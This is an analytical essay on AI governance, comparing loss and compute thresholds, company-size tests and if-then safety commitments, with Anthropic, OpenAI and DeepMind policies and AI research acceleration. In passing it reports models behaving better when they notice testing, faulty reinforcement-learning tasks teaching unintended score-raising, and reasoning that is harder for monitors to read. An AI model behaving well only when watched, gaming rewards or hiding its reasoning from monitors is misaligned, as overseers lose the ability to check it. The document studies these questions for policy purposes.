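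The timing is also uncertain. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, which is 0.032 above the top of that range, 0.70. OpenAI would need almost a year and a half to reach 0.70 at the rate of decline that Cotra and Denain calculated for 2022 to early 2026, but about two and a half months at the rate since then. A company that agreed to build a monitoring system before reaching 0.70 would have plenty of time at the slower rate but would have to rush at the faster one. A limit that forbids crossing 0.70 would work at either rate, but the company would have to stop for longer at the faster one.

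On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. It also reports them as saying that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage.

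### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but gave three reasons why a limit on loss alone would work badly. The first is that such a limit doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability score in the table comes from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a higher score means a more capable model.

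| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89, for instance, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), another Chinese account of the exchange, stresses the same reversal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain must also come from o3's longer reasoning before it answers, which loss doesn't measure either.

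Loss predicted capability better for the Claude models of 2026. Across Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and an internal model from November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248, 0.237 and 0.225, while capability scores rose from 169.9 to 174.6, 179.4 and 186.3. But the size of each fall in loss did not predict the size of the gain in capability. A fall of 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came with a gain of 4.7 points, and a fall of 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 came with a gain of 4.8. Anthropic's reinforcement learning was presumably improving over the same months, which may partly explain why scores rose as loss fell.

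The second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or test on text whose format differs from what the model has learned, without necessarily weakening the finished product. Customers don't buy pretraining loss, so commercial pressure doesn't discourage this. To look weak on a capability index, by contrast, a developer would have to ship a worse model or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie than a manipulated loss. Compute thresholds also resist crude evasion, because a developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold gives up some capability, unless distillation or better algorithms make up the difference.

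Losses are hard to compare between companies, even when every company reports honestly. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, although their capability scores are similar, at 176.4 and 179.4. Each company tests on its own private code, and some code is much more predictable than other code. Changing how text is split into tokens can also raise the loss per token without making the model worse, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that this is tolerable at first, because each company's trend is informative on its own. Those trends may be enough for tracking the pace of progress, but a common limit would require someone outside the companies to hold a shared test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

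Kaplan's third objection is that capping pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. They could apply intense reinforcement learning to a small base model, or even slip next-token prediction into that stage. A badly designed task can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

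To support the claim that larger base models are safer, Kaplan compared four models that went through post-training together. Automated audits scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because there are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. Kaplan acknowledges the problem and calls the result preliminary.

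Some evidence also counts against Kaplan's third objection. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors would improve along with the models they watch, and considers a cap on pretraining alone the greater risk. Nobody has yet compared the two risks on the same models, so the choice between them rests largely on judgment.

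Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure finished models' general capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days after training before using a new model for further research. Most of these steps respond to what a finished model does, so they depend much less on predicting capability from loss or FLOP count. But this approach gives up the chance to intervene before training, which was the main attraction of counting compute.

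## The cost of covering the wrong models

Even a system that relies on testing finished models needs a rule about which models to test, and any such rule makes two kinds of mistake. It covers some harmless models (over-inclusion), which imposes duties on their developers for little benefit, and it misses some dangerous ones (under-inclusion), which frees their developers from duties that might have prevented harm.

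A legislature can compare the two by multiplying how often each mistake happens by what it costs, and adding the results:

expected cost = (harmless models covered × cost of covering one) + (dangerous models missed × cost of missing one)

When a law fails to cover a model, the resulting harm is what the law's duties would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the model does. If the law only requires developers to publish a safety plan, it may not prevent much harm, and then leaving a model out does little damage.

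Suppose covering a harmless model costs $1 million and the yearly numbers are as follows. All the figures are invented, and 0.5 missed models a year means one every two years.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed | Total if a miss costs $10 million | Total if a miss costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 150 | 0.1 | $151 million | $160 million |
| 10^25 | 40 | 0.5 | $45 million | $90 million |
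| 10^26 | 10 | 2 | $30 million | $210 million |
| 10^27 | 1 | 4 | $41 million | $401 million |

The best threshold is 10^26 when a miss costs $10 million and 10^25 when a miss costs $100 million. In the second case, keeping the threshold at 10^26 more than doubles the total cost.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 covers 30 more harmless models and 1.5 more dangerous ones, so it is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model costs more than 20 times as much as covering a harmless one. Lowering it again to 10^24 covers another 110 harmless models and 0.4 dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if that ratio is above 275. The legislature can therefore choose 10^25 without an exact figure for the cost of a miss, as long as the ratio is between 20 and 275.

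The number of models a threshold misses is much harder to estimate than the number it covers. Researchers can count the models above the threshold and project that count forward, but regulators tend to learn of dangerous models below it only after something goes wrong. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. A law can miss an incident for reasons unrelated to compute, such as a narrow definition of reportable harm, but in the Hugging Face case McCandlish pointed to the 10^26 threshold.

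### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They estimated that the total computing power the world uses for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of one analysis's 3.4-fold, which they gave three times the weight, and the 6.3-fold suggested by the historical record. They assumed that 40% of this computing power would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern in 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023.

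Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by projecting the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run, then estimates how many other models will come close to it. In the middle scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the biggest cluster of chips costs $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come close to the largest. In the aggressive scenario, a cluster costs about $1 trillion and more than 50 models come close to the largest in 2030.

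| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, while Epoch AI's come from its two outer scenarios. If Epoch AI's middle count grows at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, well above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. Both forecasts draw on the same Epoch AI database, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

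So far the forecasts have had only a partial test. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of actual models contains 33 at or above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning started from about 30 in April of that year, so the list supports their starting point but comes too early to test the growth they forecast. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it could not confidently place below the threshold. Many developers don't publish their models' training compute, and when Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore can't say exactly how many models a threshold covers today.

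The available evidence from 2026 suggests that the middle forecasts for 10^26 may be too high. Most of the Claude models released that year took less compute than 10^26, and GPT-5 had already interrupted OpenAI's pattern of ever larger training runs. But this evidence covers only two companies, and Chinese and newer American developers may have kept closer to the trend.

The forecasts matter for the choice between the two thresholds. In April 2025, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have covered about 28 more models. By the end of 2028, it would cover about 84 more, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. If the 30 extra harmless models in the worked example tripled and nothing else changed, missing a dangerous model would have to be 60 times as bad as covering a harmless one, rather than 20 times, to justify the lower threshold. But cheaper training also makes dangerous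 models more common between the two thresholds, which lowers that ratio. A legislature that fixes a threshold for several years has to guess which effect will be larger.

Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the number of models may not build enough capacity to enforce their rules. An office staffed for 40 models but responsible for 165 could give each about a quarter of the planned attention, so a dangerous model might be covered by the law and still get little scrutiny.

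### Other ways to choose the models

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

The weakness of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run is that one company's spending can release its competitors from their duties. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5.0 × 10^24. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold about ninefold in a day, to 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on the list reach that level. Claude 3.7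 Sonnet, released the same month at about 3.4 × 10^25, would have been below the new threshold and GPT-4.5 above it, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the higher capability score in the figures Kaplan published. Developers also could not be sure in advance whether a run would be covered, since that depends on what their rivals do before the model is finished.

Another approach adds a test of the developer's size. In the federal framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the 10^25 threshold applies only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* describes another federal draft that combines roughly 10^26 FLOP with $500 million in revenue. These tests protect start-ups, and revenue is easier to audit than compute. But a company's income has little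 to do with what its model can do. Both rules would exempt a small firm that distils a strong model cheaply, and the second would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with no customers. Anthropic's spending test is meant to cover such a laboratory, but only once it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues for regulating the company instead of the model. It suggests a trigger such as total yearly spending on AI research or compute, with rules that deal mainly with the developer's procedures and activities. Such a trigger would cover a large company with harmless products but not a small group that modifies someone else's open-weight model. The proposal keeps rules on models and their uses in a lesser role, and those rules would have to cover the small group.

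Measured capability is the most direct indicator of danger. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. But test results can't be used to decide who has to test, because they exist only after testing. If the duty to test applies only to models known to exceed the threshold, developers have no reason to find out whether theirs do. If it applies to every model, developers must also test those that pose little danger.

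For this reason, most proposals combine filters. LawAI, a legal research institute, advised California's expert group to use compute thresholds together with exemptions, tiered duties and capability evaluations. It would judge a definition of covered models by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to get around, and whether it is clear and flexible.

Combining filters doesn't remove the trade-off between missing dangerous models and covering harmless ones. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of dangerous models and covers 20% of harmless ones, with independent errors. Covering only models caught by both filters misses 19% of the dangerous models and covers 4% of the harmless ones. Covering models caught by either filter misses 1% and covers 36%. Real filters overlap, since companies with high revenue also tend to use a lot of compute, so the actual differences would be smaller. But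 joining a compute threshold to a revenue test with "and", as both federal proposals do, always reduces the burden on harmless models at the risk of missing more dangerous ones.

### The dispute over the 10^25 threshold

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill's compute threshold on X. He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

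Sacks is right that start-ups can cross 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Inflection and Mistral had both done so by early 2024, with models at about 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25. The forecasts also support his "eventually", at least for models. But the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only a dozen organisations, several of them outside the United States, so in mid-2025 the threshold was far from covering most of Silicon Valley.

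The complaint also depends on whether the bill has a company-size test. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language, and that framework exempts any developer below both financial limits. If the draft kept this test, a start-up with a model at 10^25 FLOP would have no duties until it passed one of those limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar defence in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue.

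Cimino's reply dealt mostly with critics who thought the draft too weak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the reply under four headings: the bill's power to override state laws, the procedure for blocking a model, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and updates. None of them covers the reach of the compute threshold. Cimino said the level of harm came straight from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Mowshowitz regards that level as a compromise between industry, which wants it higher, and people worried about AI, who want it lower. He thinks incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face have shifted the balance. In the formula, those incidents raised the estimated cost of a miss.

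The draft's clause on blocking dangerous models gives more weight to the harm of wrongly blocking a model than to the harm of wrongly allowing one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to stop a model, and that the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

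Hashim also criticises the draft as rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, and only Congress could strengthen the rules. If the compute threshold were equally hard to change, the drafters would have to choose one that would stay suitable for years. The European Commission can revise its threshold without a new law, so it can correct an error more easily.

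Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used by leading models and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If leading models do use only about 10^27 FLOP, the largest training runs have grown more slowly than in Epoch AI's middle scenario, which put them at about 7 × 10^27 by November.

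The article asserts the size of the burden without giving a figure for the cost of compliance. Training costs give a sense of scale. Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $8 million. If compliance cost $1 million per model, as in the invented example, it would add about an eighth to the cost of that run, but only a thousandth to a research budget of $1 billion.

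A sum of costs like the one in the formula does not show how the burden differs between firms. Covering 165 models at $1 million each would cost $165 million, which is tiny beside the $200 billion cluster in Epoch AI's middle scenario, but a $1 million expense could still decide whether a small firm trains a model. Kumar and Manning expect that rules of this kind might also make companies less willing to release models above the threshold. The public would then lose useful models, and that loss would not appear in any company's compliance budget.

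## If-then commitments and the time they need

Compute thresholds and tests of company size have to identify risky models before anyone has examined them. Under an if-then commitment, the result of testing a model triggers the safeguards. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research centre GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Such a policy still needs forecasts, above all a forecast of the lead time.

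### The parts of a commitment

A complete if-then commitment has a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a promise about what the developer will do if the safeguard is late. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), checks on which users may have exemptions, payments to people who report ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model's weights. In its strict form, the promise is to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready.

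Choosing the thresholds requires forecasting harms, and the choice can look wrong later. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, perhaps because the company no longer thought them likely to cause a catastrophe. The hack involving Hugging Face the same year made the omission of cyber operations look strange.

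The test in an if-then commitment relies mainly on observation, although testers can miss an ability. Preparing the safeguard requires forecasting how long it will take to build and when the model will need it.

The promise to stop requires no forecast, and it makes errors in the other parts of the commitment less dangerous. If a developer keeps the promise and a safeguard is late, the developer loses some months of business. If the developer would break it, the public's safety depends on the timing forecast being right. Holding back a release doesn't prevent every danger, because a thief can steal an unreleased model, and a model can speed up AI research inside the company. To address those dangers, the developer has to stop during training or have the safeguards ready before training ends.

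### How large the safety buffer has to be

Suppose an ability doubles every few months and the developer needs a certain lead time between the alarm and the danger. The ability keeps growing during that time, so the alarm has to sound at a lower level than the dangerous one. The ratio between the two levels is the safety buffer:

required margin = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

The lead time has to cover the interval between tests as well as the time needed to build the safeguard. If a developer tests every three months, a model can pass the alarm level the day after one test and go unnoticed until the next. A safeguard that takes nine months to build therefore requires twelve months of lead time.

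| Lead time needed | Margin if ability doubles every 7 months | Margin if ability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 32 |

The doubling times are METR's old and recent estimates for the length of tasks that models complete. If a developer set a margin of 2.4 for the slower pace, progress at the faster pace would use it up in 4.6 months, and a safeguard that takes nine months to build would arrive more than four months late. Doubling the pace of progress squares the required margin, so an error in the forecast matters more the longer the safeguard takes to build.

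A wider margin also has drawbacks. If the danger began with tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours (an invented figure), a developer who needed nine months to prepare would set its warning threshold at 41 hours for the slower pace and 18 hours for the faster one. The lower threshold would flag more models that are still harmless, and the developer would have to start paying for safeguards sooner.

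Task length is only a proxy here for the ability the developer is guarding against. Kinniment and colleagues measured mostly software work, and a model's ability to help make a pathogen could grow faster, more slowly or in jumps. Jumps matter because developers test separate models, not points on a smooth curve. If a company trains a new model every six months and ability doubles every 3.6 months, each model is 3.2 times as capable as the last. One new model could then cross the entire 2.4-fold margin between the alarm and the danger, and the company would learn of both at the same time.

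### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic's first policy used effective compute instead of task length. It required the company to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from post-training. The company also had to set its alarms with a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

A footnote in the current policy gives growth rates that can be used to calculate how long that buffer would last. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress is a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise threefold, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months. In the worst case, the company loses three of those months waiting for the next test and has 6.8 months to prepare. The footnote also describes progress at twice the rate, with effective compute rising 81-fold in a year. The same buffer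 then lasts 4.9 months, and the worst case leaves 1.9 months to prepare.

Anthropic removed the fixed buffer in October 2024, after one year. It explained that new research can make a specific method outdated, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size. Staff instead had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change a model's results. Anthropic also lengthened the three-month interval to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. These reasons are plausible, but the policy still depended on a forecast, which was now a judgment inside the company instead of a published number that outsiders could check against the pace of progress.

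Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state, and later that month it put the standard into effect. Anthropic said the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which is more likely than theft by an employee, though the timing also fits a company running short of time.

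Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) made the largest change. Earlier versions described safeguards for two levels beyond the company's current models, while this one specified them only for the next level. It also dropped the language that implied a pause.

| Version | Testing and buffer | If safeguards are late |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months; sixfold buffer | Pause, except in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor |
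| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests after every fourfold rise or six months of post-training gains; no fixed buffer | Pause, unless a competitor reaches the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

Those situations are narrow. Anthropic will delay a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Both conditions require Anthropic to know a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models, and the first also requires a forecast of what those rivals will build next. The company added in April that it might pause in other cases, but it did not promise to.

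### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It therefore divided its policy into plans it will carry out alone and stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. One of the stricter measures is security roughly equal to Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights.

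Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also gave practical reasons. Williams and Freund report that he described how much effort the existing protections had taken and claimed that nobody can currently reach RAND's highest security level, 5. A promise to pause until such security exists could mean stopping indefinitely. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would have triggered very expensive measures or a halt.

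Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to accept most of it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the earlier versions contained an escape clause in a footnote. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks, which is the option they prefer.

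Critics argue that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, and that some of those people now trust the company's other commitments less. Williams and Freund accept that a pause, unlike a report, would have been a costly and therefore credible sign that the danger was serious, and might have moved governments to act. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as the precedent, without adding anything in return. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has.

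Dropping the promise to pause also made Anthropic's policy more dependent on forecasting. A wrong estimate of lead time would previously have led to a delay, at least on paper, but now it leaves a dangerous model running with unfinished safeguards unless the company chooses to stop.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research affects all the others, because a company whose AI speeds up research has less time to prepare for everything else. Under the current policy, a company-wide threshold of this kind is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" twice the normal rate of progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The normal rate is the pace Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI or the fastest pace it sustained without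 that help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure the speed-up from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. On their main measure, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

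Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

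A buffer meant to last nine months at the old pace lasts 4.7 months at METR's estimate of 1.9 times that pace. It lasts between 3.2 and 6 months across the confidence interval, and 6.4 months at the estimate that includes other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A buffer sized to last nine months at 1.3 times the old pace would have lasted 6.2 months at METR's estimate.

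Overall progress is also a late sign that research is speeding up. Cotra (2026) explains why with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute depends on both algorithms, which researchers improve, and training compute, which they don't speed up. In the policy's own example, doubling the rate of progress means effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. If training compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one.

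Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, so a gain of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. After allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that roughly ten times as much labour is needed, but calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The equal weighting is an assumption, but under any similar model, AI would already be doing an enormous amount of the work by the time overall progress had doubled.

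Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had earlier called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

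Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic told prospective investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

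Zinner also compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened to it before. It wrote that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time test scores rise faster, the research behind them is finished. A company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would have had two years' worth of progress by the time it acted. If the trigger is expected acceleration instead, safeguards can start before that year is over.

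The drawback is that outsiders cannot check it. They can compare a claim about test scores with the scores, but Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's report. That report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

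An overly pessimistic forecast would do little harm here, because the safeguards it triggers are light. Anthropic has promised to keep detailed logs of its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, fund ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and improve its own attacks on its safeguards. Almost all of this would be worth doing even if progress slowed.

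A forecast that came too late, or safeguards that were too weak, would be far more serious. For the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry show that even a hostile government or a company's own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it says it cannot commit to this alone. The threshold has been met, but Anthropic has not unconditionally promised to have the safeguards it considers necessary in place, or to stop until it does.

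### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's 2025 survey of company policies found that many share the same main elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting and a testing schedule. The policies differ in how much warning they allow for.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) has two levels of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For AI that improves itself, the framework defines Critical in two ways. The leading indicator is a research agent of superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months.

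A safeguard that waited for the lagging indicator would come very late. Three months at five times the old speed bring as much progress as fifteen months at the old speed, so a nine-month buffer would run out well before the acceleration was confirmed. OpenAI committed to halting further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. That is a stronger promise than Anthropic now makes, but OpenAI could not estimate how long a halt would last because it had not yet specified the safeguards.

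Google DeepMind linked its warnings to its test schedule. In 2024, it aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests. This makes the formula's lead time at least as long as the interval between tests. Building a safeguard might take three times that long, so the alert does not by itself guarantee enough time.

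The policies of Anthropic's two main rivals already contained weaker forms of its collective-action argument. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if other developers offered similar protection.

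### What the commitments cost

A deadline can produce safeguards faster, and Anthropic counts this pressure among the successes of its earlier policy. It can also produce worse safeguards, because a developer with four months to do nine months' work has to cut something. The developer might defend against fewer kinds of attackers, test the safeguard less thoroughly, or slightly reinterpret the threshold. Each of these changes can be reasonable, which makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the developer is correcting a mistake or backing away from its commitment.

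An episode in August 2026 illustrates the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But nobody can measure such a quantity to within 2%, and a company that decides for itself whether it has crossed a sharp threshold has an incentive to round down.

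Lighter consequences should weaken that incentive. Anthropic did declare the threshold met about three months later, under a policy that no longer threatened it with a pause, as we would expect from Karnofsky's argument. But one case can't confirm the argument, and outside scrutiny may have mattered as much as the milder rules. By then METR had published its own estimate and Cotra had said publicly that the line was crossed. The company had also had time to look for substantial acceleration before full automation, since in May METR (2026) had criticised its February assessment for missing that possibility. Lighter consequences also make the declaration less useful, because a company does little to reduce a danger if admitting it requires few sacrifices.

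A developer that stops alone loses more ground the longer it stops. In the earlier example, the safeguard arrives about 4.4 months late. If the developer stops for that long while its competitors' models double in task length every 3.6 months, those models end the period with 2.3 times the task length they started with. OpenAI's pause on its top models in September shows that a company can bear a halt of some length, although its leaders complained of the competitive harm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, and as warning investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves AI.

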